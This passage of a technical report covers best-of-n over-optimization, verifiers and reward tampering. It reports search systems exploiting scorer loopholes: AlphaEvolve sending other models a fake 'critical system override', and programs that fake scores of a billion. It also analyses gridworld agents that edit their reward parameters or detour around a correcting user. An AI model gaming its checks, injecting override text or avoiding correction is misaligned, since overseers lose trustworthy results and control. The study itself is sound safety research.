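With $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms are equal at n ≈ 54, where each is about 0.07. The best guarantee any method could offer is on the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.02 here. Because constants are omitted, 54 isn't a recommendation, but the scaling is informative. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth raises the n at which the terms balance by a factor of about 4.6.

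The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of errors. A reward model that overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point, and is otherwise perfect, also has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. With 54 draws the chance of drawing such an answer is 0.5%, but with 10,000 draws it is 63%. Another reward model with the same $\varepsilon$ might make smaller errors on one answer in 54, which would do harm at a much smaller n. A builder therefore cannot tell from the validation error alone where the decline will begin.

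Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot reach the best possible guarantee in general, even with an ideal n. It comes close to that guarantee when coverage is good for every answer and not only on average. Suppose the better policy gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the starting policy gives them 50% and 0.001% of the time. The average ratio of the better policy's probability to the starting policy's is about 12, but the largest is 1,000. In the earlier example every ratio was 4, so the average and the largest were the same. This is typical of tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n should do nearly as well as possible on them.

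Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. Instead of always returning the top answer, it gives an answer with score $r$ a weight of

$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is a caution setting (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the curves above) and the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then draws answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Take four equally common answers with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the value of $\lambda$ is 2/3, and the method returns them 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$ it always returns the top one.

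The advantage is that $\beta$ limits how much more likely any answer can become. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is about a factor of 20. An overrated answer that the starting policy gives once in 10,000 draws then appears at most about once in 500, whether the system draws a thousand candidates or a million. With the right $\beta$, the method reaches the best possible guarantee, but that value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a builder rarely knows.

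In experiments with 8,192 draws, the reward model mattered more than the method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were within the noise. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but did not tune n for best-of-n.

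### When the true reward rises and then falls

If a builder can obtain some true rewards, a guarantee for the worst case is less important. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat the true reward as a function $r(u)$ of an answer's score percentile. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

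Suppose an answer whose reward-model score is at percentile $u$ (from 0 to 1) has true quality $r(u) = u - 0.5u^{20}$. Quality rises with score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the highest score. The expected quality of the selected answer is $n/(n+1) - 0.5n/(n+20)$, which is 0.48 at n = 1, 0.75 at n = 8 and 0.60 at n = 64. The best n is 8, where the selected answer is at the 89th percentile on average.

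Khalaf and colleagues claim that, for any bounded true reward, $f$ has at most one peak or trough. The true reward would then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the slope of $r$ at the bottom and top percentiles. This claim is too general. Adding $0.6u^{400}$ to the example makes answers in the top 1% improve again with their score. The average true reward is then 0.76 at n = 9, 0.69 at n = 64 and 0.94 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The single-peak result holds if $r$ rises and then falls only once. That is plausible for many reward models, but a builder should check it by measuring a wide range of n, including values past the first dip.

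Their program HedgeTune estimates the best setting from a sample of answers with both scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the point where the slope of $f$ is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The true rewards can come from people or from a judge that is too expensive to run on every request. If $f$ has several turning points, the solver may return a local minimum.

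HedgeTune can also tune two softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with more weight on higher scores, as a planner with a temperature does. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, $1 + N$, where $N$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and returns the one with the highest score. Since $\mu$ need not be a whole number, it gives finer control than n. If scores are evenly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 of the lowest possible KL divergence for a given average score.

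In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score accurate except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. The best setting was no selection when higher scores went with lower true reward from the start.

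### Heavy-tailed errors

The true reward can keep rising with n even when the scores are noisy. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the reward and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement, so the true reward rises with n. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for small bounded errors. But the true reward fell in their experiments, so they conclude that their reward models had another kind of error, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the training data.

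Heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, can also cause a decline. A simple approximation assumes that the score is exactly right for 99.9% of answers and that the rest have errors so large that they always outrank the others, in an order unrelated to their true reward. If true rewards follow a standard bell curve, the average true reward of the returned answer is $0.999^n$ times the average of the highest of n true rewards. This is 1.7 at n = 16, 2.3 at n = 128, 1.2 at n = 1,024 and 0.06 at n = 4,096. As n grows further, it approaches 0, the average for an answer picked at random.

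Khalaf and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, for the result that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning does not solve this problem. For example, suppose a useless answer has a probability of one in a million and a score of 10,000, while ordinary answers score around 0. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has an average score of 100, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08, so the penalty hardly discourages it. Best-of-n would need at least 10,000 draws to raise the answer's probability to 1%, so it cannot make this shift with a small n. But if a million different answers have such errors, they can cause trouble together even if each answer is rare, so a builder should look at how errors are distributed across all the highest-scoring answers.

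### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question the use of average reward as the goal and consider win rate instead. Win rate depends on how often an answer is preferred in pairwise comparisons, which they argue is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate under minimal conditions on the starting policy and the reward model, and that earlier methods are suboptimal. Too large an n still causes over-optimization, and they give a variant that provably prevents it.

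Win rate and average reward can disagree sharply. Suppose a system's answers score 0.1 higher than the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons and 5 lower in the other 10%. Its win rate is 90%, but its average reward is 0.41 lower. Win rate may be the right target for a writing assistant whose failures are mostly harmless, but someone building a system that gives medical advice needs a measure that counts how bad the failures are.

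| Work | Measure | Main assumptions | Result for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Average reward | Bell-curve rewards; information comes only from M comparisons | The gain levels off as KL approaches $\ln(pM)$ |
| Huang and colleagues | Average reward in the worst case | Known mean squared error and average coverage | Suboptimal in general, near-optimal with good coverage of every answer |
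| Khalaf and colleagues | Average reward | Builder can sample true rewards | The best n can be estimated from data |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate | Minimal conditions on the policy and reward model | Optimal with a well-chosen n |

The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block are therefore consistent. Both show that too large an n can do harm, and neither can be used to set n without measurements from the builder's own system.

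### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A builder can also change the score so that a larger n does less damage. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from answers that look unlike typical ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from ordinary answers. On an unfamiliar answer, the prediction tends to be worse, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

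$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}.$$

The training requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The researchers trained the penalty on GSM8K. They tested it with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same weak reward model that lowered accuracy in Huang and colleagues' experiments, varying n from 1 to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

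| Ranking by | GSM8K: best n / 512 | MATH-500: best n / 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination was 3.3 points more accurate than the reward model alone when each used its best n, and 9.6 points more accurate at n = 512. Yu and colleagues describe the combination as improving steadily with n, but its accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak. On MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning, the penalty worked best without the reward model, which was evidently misleading on these tasks.

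The penalty alone also beat the reward model on GSM8K, which suggests that choosing a typical answer is useful in itself. On one problem, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required marker before the final number, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th place to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring the expected format. The penalty would help less on tasks where the best answers are unusual, since it lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad.

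The penalty's strength did not need precise tuning. With scores and penalties on the same scale, a $\lambda$ of 0.6 or 0.8 gave at least 80% accuracy at n = 512. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much worse, with at most 74.9% accuracy. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely but detected unfamiliar answers less well, probably because it predicted the features of those answers accurately too. Low training error is therefore a poor criterion for choosing the predictor.

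### A procedure for choosing n

A builder can measure the whole curve from one large batch of answers. Draw $N$ answers to a prompt, sort them from the lowest score to the highest, and let $r_i$ be the true reward of the answer in place $i$. The chance that this answer has the highest score in a random subset of n answers is $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, so the estimated true reward of best-of-n is

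$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, r_i.$$

With four answers and n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both average over subsets this way, which gives much less noisy results than drawing a new batch for every n.

Labelling every answer is practical when a program or an automatic judge provides the true reward. With human judges, it is cheaper to label only the winners, which are the first answer and the answers the reward model scores highest among the first two, the first four, and so on up to 1,024. Each doubling produces a new winner only half the time, so a prompt needs about six labels on average.

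1. **Choose the prompts and the judge.** Use prompts that the reward model has not trained on and that resemble those in deployment. Take the true reward from people, known correct answers or a stronger judge. A judge that learned from the same labels as the reward model may share its errors and hide the decline.

2. **Measure well past the n you expect to use.** Aouad and colleagues went up to 8,192 on 128 prompts. Include n = 1, since the reward model may make answers worse from the start.

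3. **Plot the true reward against the score as well as against n.** Bell-curve noise produces a roughly straight line with a slope below 1, because part of every increase in score is error. If the line bends downwards, the reward model is less reliable at high scores. Once it turns down, the system is over-optimizing.

4. **Compare n with 2n on the same prompts.** If the change in true reward has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.07. In the invented example, this is enough to detect the fall between n = 147 and n = 60,000, but the difference of 0.01 between n = 64 and n = 147 would take about 40,000 prompts. That difference is too small to justify the search.

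5. **Take the smallest n whose true reward is within one standard error of the best.** Then test it on new prompts. The highest of several noisy measurements overstates the gain, for the same reason that the highest of several scores does.

6. **Check separate groups of prompts and the extreme scores.** A good average can hide a task like BigBench-Hard, where accuracy fell to 1.7%. Have someone read the winners at ten times the chosen n, because severe errors that are still too rare to affect the average often appear there first. If one group declines early, give it a smaller n or a different reward model.

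7. **Repeat the measurement when the starting policy, the reward model or the mix of prompts changes.** Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak for two sizes of policy, but they tested only those two. They also warn that their curves may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

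## Selecting answers with tests and verifiers

A reward model scores an answer, whereas a verifier is meant to check whether the answer is correct. For example, a coding assistant can write fifty programs, run each against a set of tests, and return one that passes. If the check were always right, drawing more samples could only help, without the over-optimization that limits n with a reward model. Real checks let some wrong answers through, and which ones depends on the evaluator.

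| Evaluator | What it does | Wrong answers it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | Predicts whether an answer is correct | Anything that resembles a correct answer closely enough |
| Unit tests | Run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs | Programs that fail on other inputs |
| Scoring program | Computes a number from the answer, such as a cost or an area | Answers that break a rule nobody coded, or that exploit rounding |
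| Formal proof checker | Checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic | Valid proofs of a statement that misstates the problem |

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a problem are right, every right answer passes the check, and 5% of wrong answers also pass. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are right and pass, and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones pass too. Only 500 of the 975 accepted answers, or about 51%, are therefore right. Sampling another 10,000 answers would not change this percentage.

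Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws n answers and returns a random one of those that pass. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $\tau$ the chance that a right answer passes, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes. The chance that any given answer passes is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, and the chance that the system returns a right answer is

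$$S_n = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, and the fraction is the share of passing answers that are right. Only the bracket depends on n, so increasing n cannot raise the chance of success above the fraction.

| Draws | 5% solve rate: a right answer exists | 5% solve rate: system returns one | 1% solve rate: a right answer exists | 1% solve rate: system returns one |
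|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 63% | 17% |
| No limit | 100% | 51% | 100% | 17% |

Harder problems have a lower ceiling on accuracy, even when the check is equally strict. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\tau/f$, which is 20 here. At a 5% solve rate, a pass raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51%. At a 1% solve rate, it raises them from 1:99 to only 20:99, or about 17%. For accepted answers to be right 95% of the time at that solve rate, the check could pass only about one wrong answer in 1,900. To confirm such a low rate with 95% confidence, a builder would have to run the check on about 5,600 wrong answers and see it reject them all.

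### Learned verifiers and repeated judging

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) presented an early and influential learned verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and used it for best-of-n selection. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this ranking and reserve "verification" for checks that accept or reject each answer separately. A verifier that ranks answers is in effect a reward model for correctness, so a builder should choose n by measuring the true reward, as with any other reward model.

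Many systems now use a general-purpose language model to judge answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to MATH-500. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones, so a judge's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8.

Asking several judges would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. In the 5% example, a second independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 51% to 95%. But a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls raised acceptance of right answers to 95.5% and of wrong ones to 53.4%, so a pass became slightly less informative. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the system returned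 a right answer 4.8 percentage points more often when it drew 64 answers.

How well ranking by score works also depends on the task. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

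A verifier can also hurt performance by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes bugs in real software repositories, where a language model scored each fix for correctness. When the agent made one attempt, discarding fixes scored below 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it had nothing to submit in place of a rejected fix. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

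He proposes choosing these settings from a small labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 answers per problem. Across his tests, at least one version of this method came within 0.8 points of the setting that turned out to be best. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one test. The pilot has to generate answers with the same model as the final system, because a check's error rates change when a different model writes the answers.

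### Judging a program without running it

Some answers are slow to check. An agent that builds machine-learning systems may write dozens of programs, each of which takes hours to train and score. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to read two programs and predict which would score higher if run. They call it a World Reward Model, but in this report's terms it is a reward model, not a world model, because it doesn't predict what happens during the run.

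ForeCritic has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, while general-purpose language models did so 53–62% of the time. On the 38% of pairs where it was most confident, it was right 95.2% of the time.

Lee and colleagues argue that imagining a run adds no evidence about the real one, because the imagined result comes from the same code and task description that the judge already has. Suppose that, given everything in those inputs, program A has a 70% chance of winning. A judge that always picks A is right 70% of the time. A world model that knows the odds exactly, but imagines one run and picks its winner, chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It is right with probability

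$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

Averaging many imagined runs brings this back to 70%. Raising it further requires at least part of a real run, such as training on a small sample of the data. For the same reason, a planner's own simulations can't show whether the drawer is locked.

The theorem concerns the information available, not how well a particular network uses it. Working through a run step by step may help a limited network extract more from the code, much as writing out a sum helps a person who already has all the numbers. The experiments don't settle which approach is better either. ForeCritic scored 54.5% before training on real results, so that training evidently accounts for most of its advantage over general-purpose judges. A fair test would use the same data to train a model that predicts runs, and Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training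 signals.

Its accuracy is also lower than the headline figure on programs that were not in its training data. All 26 tasks in the test appeared in training, as did many of the programs. Accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs where both programs were new. It was 70.3% on programs that an agent wrote for ten tasks from another benchmark. A general-purpose model scored 63.7% on those programs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

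The researchers then tested ForeCritic in three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, which normally run every candidate, it replaced those runs until the final submission. The average time per task fell from 53 minutes to 12 in AIDE and from 62 to 8 in ML-Master, and average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals. In ForeAgent, it replaced a language-model judge, and the score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A different fast judge, which was right on only 56% of pairs, lowered the scores of all three agents. These figures come from one run on each of ten tasks, so small differences mean little.

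ForeCritic predicts the chance of winning, so choosing by its predictions favours a high win rate over a high average score. Someone who cares about severe failures needs a model that predicts the score itself.

### Tests and the cost of a wrong answer

Running a program on test inputs adds evidence only about those inputs. Stroebl and colleagues measured how much the untested inputs matter on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each of several models, used the original tests as the verifier, and then checked the programs that passed against the much larger HumanEval+ test set.

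Among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many samples it generates. This was true of several of the models when compared with GPT-4o. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

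Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite trend. On the same tasks, 1.5% of wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. But Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch but much rarer.

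When a system samples programs until one passes the tests, later passes are less trustworthy, because the easy tasks are soon finished and mostly hard ones remain. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving half its tasks on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving the other half, and wrong programs pass the tests 5% of the time. Programs that pass on the first attempt are correct 87% of the time, but those that first pass on the tenth attempt are correct only 18% of the time, since nearly all of them are for hard tasks.

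The best number of attempts then depends on how much harm a wrong program does, and it is zero if the harm is great enough. Suppose a right program scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and returning nothing scores 0. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a program that passes on that attempt is right more than 80% of the time. In this example the figure is 81% on the second attempt and 71% on the third, so the system should stop after two. With the same scoring, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on HumanEval was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

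### Loopholes in scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses computed scores to select programs on a large scale. A language model rewrites programs, a scoring program runs each new version, and the model then rewrites the better-scoring ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

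The team also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. In one problem, the goal was to find a convex polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first version of the check accepted approximately equal distances, which a search can achieve by crowding corners together until the differences are negligible. The final version divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding made the score worse.

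For a problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube. Otherwise, nearly parallel cylinders that meet extremely far away could pass the check because of rounding errors.

Using a language model in the scorer created another kind of loophole. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function by asking a cheap language model simple questions about it. Eventually, the programs asked questions that led the model to print the function in its reply. The researchers stopped this by restricting the model's replies to "yes" and "no", though many of the answers were still wrong.

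In a second game, the programs questioned three language models playing the guards of a logic puzzle. The search soon found a strategy that should have earned the full $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. Simpler wording raised this to $94. The search reached $110 with a message announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guard to tell the truth. That strategy depends on the guards believing the fake override, so the perfect score doesn't show that it solves the puzzle.

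Other groups have found scorers that left out part of the task. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an attempt to shrink a language model's working memory by choosing what to discard. Two of four early runs matched the uncompressed model because missing code kept them from discarding anything, and the scorer never checked how much they kept.

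According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), three of five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Repeated selection makes such exploits a bigger problem than in best-of-n, where one faulty candidate doesn't produce others. One scorer calculated the cost of a data-transfer plan from prices that the plan itself supplied. Rerunning the scorer gave the same false result, so only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

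A candidate program can also tamper with the score if it runs in the same process as the scorer. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes one that replaced a standard statistical function with a function returning a billion, and another that printed a score of a billion and exited. The remedy is to run the candidate separately, pass only its proposed solution to the scorer, and check that solution against the original task data.

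Such behaviour is not inevitable. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs in which error messages often revealed where the scorer's files were, and no program tried to read those files. In two runs, programs used error messages to send back results they had computed, but the results contained no hidden test data.

A search can also overfit a scorer that has no bug. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares a program from a search that could see the scorer with one from a search that could not. The first program contained settings tuned to the scorer's five fixed types of signal. On new kinds of data, its score fell from 0.81 to 0.69, while the second program's score rose from 0.72 to 0.73. Selecting the program with the higher original score would therefore have selected the one that did worse on the new data. The two programs came from different methods, so the comparison only illustrates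 the problem.

Rescoring the winner on tests not used in the search would have caught this, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) recommends doing so. Rescoring also helps with noise, which leads automated searches to select inferior agent designs, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). But new tests run by the same faulty scorer will repeat its mistakes. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, reports that the system's visual displays revealed that some apparently perfect scores came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

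A search for numerical results can use a fast scorer if the published claim relies on a slower, stricter check afterward. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) searched with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. The researchers then converted the winning solution to exact fractions and recomputed every quantity, rounding each logarithm in the direction that kept the final bound valid.

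### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker has no bugs, $f$ is zero and the ceiling in Iyengar's formula is 100%, however hard the problem is. Even a model that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful, since 30,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stroebl and colleagues therefore classify proof checkers as oracles, and point out that wrongly rejecting a good answer matters less here because the system can generate another.

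Few answers come with a proof that a machine can check. AlphaEvolve found one geometric construction in three dimensions, and Georgiev and colleagues used two other AI systems to write a proof for it and translate the proof into Lean, a language for formal proofs. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics that the system could not translate, so the mathematicians had to check the argument by hand.

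The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is valid. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Definitions can cause a similar mismatch. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning.

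Unlike a 5% false-pass rate, a mistake in the statement affects every sample for that problem. A search is also likely to find the empty-list program first, since it is much easier to write and prove correct than a real sorting program. A person therefore needs to read the statement carefully before the search begins, but has to read only that one statement, even if the system generates thousands of proofs.

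## Deciding which reward function judges a plan

A planner that acts in the physical world may be able to access the program that scores its plans. Suppose the drawer robot's reward function is a file on a computer in the same kitchen, and one candidate plan has the robot connect to the computer and edit the file so that every state earns a reward of 1. Whether the planner picks this plan depends on which version of the file scores the steps after the edit.

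### Two objectives that differ by one subscript

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in state $S_t$ as $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. Here $\Theta_t$ stands for the parameters of the reward function at step $t$, such as the weights of a reward model or the contents of the robot's file. At step $k$ of an episode with $m$ steps, a planner can maximize either of two sums:

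$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The standard sum scores each future state with the reward function that will be in place when the agent reaches that state, so the planner predicts the reward it will receive. If the edited file gives a reward of 1 on each of the next 20 steps, the editing plan scores 20, while opening the drawer scores 1.

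The current sum scores every future state by the reward function in force at step $k$, even if the plan changes that function. The file at step $k$ gives reward only when the drawer opens, so a plan that edits the file and leaves the drawer shut scores 0. This method, called current-reward-function optimization, removes the motive to edit the file and doesn't need a tampering penalty or a lock on the computer to do so.

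A standard planner uses its world model to predict future rewards, while a current-reward-function planner predicts future states and scores them with its present reward function. A planner like TD-MPC2 appears to be the second kind because it scores predicted states with its current reward network, unless that network has learned to predict the reward signal itself, which would take separate tests to find out. Its value function can reintroduce the standard objective. If that function was trained on received rewards, and some of them came from an altered reward function, it will rate the states that follow an alteration highly, and this can decide the score of a three-step plan. To prevent this, a builder would have to rescore the stored experience with the current reward function before training the value function on it.

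### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the objectives in a gridworld, a simulated room divided into tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and at every step it receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values. When it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile in a corner of the room, and stepping on that tile switches the parameter between 1 and −1.

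The room contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the goal area has space for all three, and the direct route, which goes past the user, leaves 20 steps with the objects in place. A detour around the user leaves 18, and a detour that also flips the diamond parameter leaves 15. For each plan, the table gives the return that three kinds of agent predict and the return by the user's own standard. Each agent's chosen plan is in bold.

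| Plan | Standard agent | Anticipating agent | Ignoring agent | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, past the user | 20 | −20 | **40** | 20 |
| Detour around the user | 36 | **36** | 36 | −36 |
| Detour, then flip the diamond parameter | **45** | 15 | 30 | −15 |

The standard agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3 per step.

The other two agents score the future by today's parameters, but they make different predictions about their own later behaviour. The anticipating agent predicts that it will pursue diamonds after a correction. Under today's function, a diamond is worth −1 per step, so the agent expects meeting the user to lead to a loss of 20. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks.

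The ignoring agent plans as if it will keep gathering rocks whatever happens to its parameters. It takes the direct route because that is the shortest, and the user corrects it on the way. It then plans with the corrected reward function and gathers the diamond, as intended, so it never earns the reward of 40 it predicted. A builder who compares predicted and received returns to detect model exploitation should therefore expect a gap after each correction.

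Everitt and colleagues call the two designs TI-considering and TI-ignoring. TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning an agent's later choices undo its earlier ones. For example, an agent that receives its correction late may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

The ignoring agent succeeds partly because the user stands on the direct route. The agent has no motive to avoid or seek correction. If the user had been in a far corner, it would have gathered rocks. If a parameter tile had been on its route, it would have flipped the parameter by accident. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

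### From Gödel machines to a theorem

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His 2007 Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. It judges simulated futures by its current reward function. A year later, Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents will generally try to preserve their goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analysed self-modifying agents mathematically in 2011.

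*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved what three types of agent would do if they could change themselves at will. Its example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface. The agent can replace its utility function (which serves as a reward function here) with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move.

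A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. With a discount factor of 0.9, typing the command is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible value, so it is optimal in any position on the board. A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present function and predicts how its modified self would play. That self would have no reason to win, so typing the command lowers the predicted score. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on playing as before. Typing the command makes no difference to its predicted score, so the agent might type it by accident.

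The realistic agent corresponds to the anticipating agent in the gridworld, and the ignorant agent to the ignoring one. In 2016 the researchers concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They treated ignorance as a defect because it may lead the agent to damage itself. In the 2021 paper, the same ignorance lets the user correct the agent. The conclusions differ because the 2016 theorem measures success by the original utility function, which is assumed to be correct, whereas the gridworld agent starts with a wrong one.

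The theorem covers agents that optimize perfectly and know which of their actions are self-modifications. A planner that samples 256 sequences in a learned world model does neither, so the theorem shows what the planner's objective favours but does not guarantee how the planner will behave.

### What the reward function must not do

The 2021 claims about the gridworld agents rest on three assumptions about the reward function.

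| Assumption | Meaning | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
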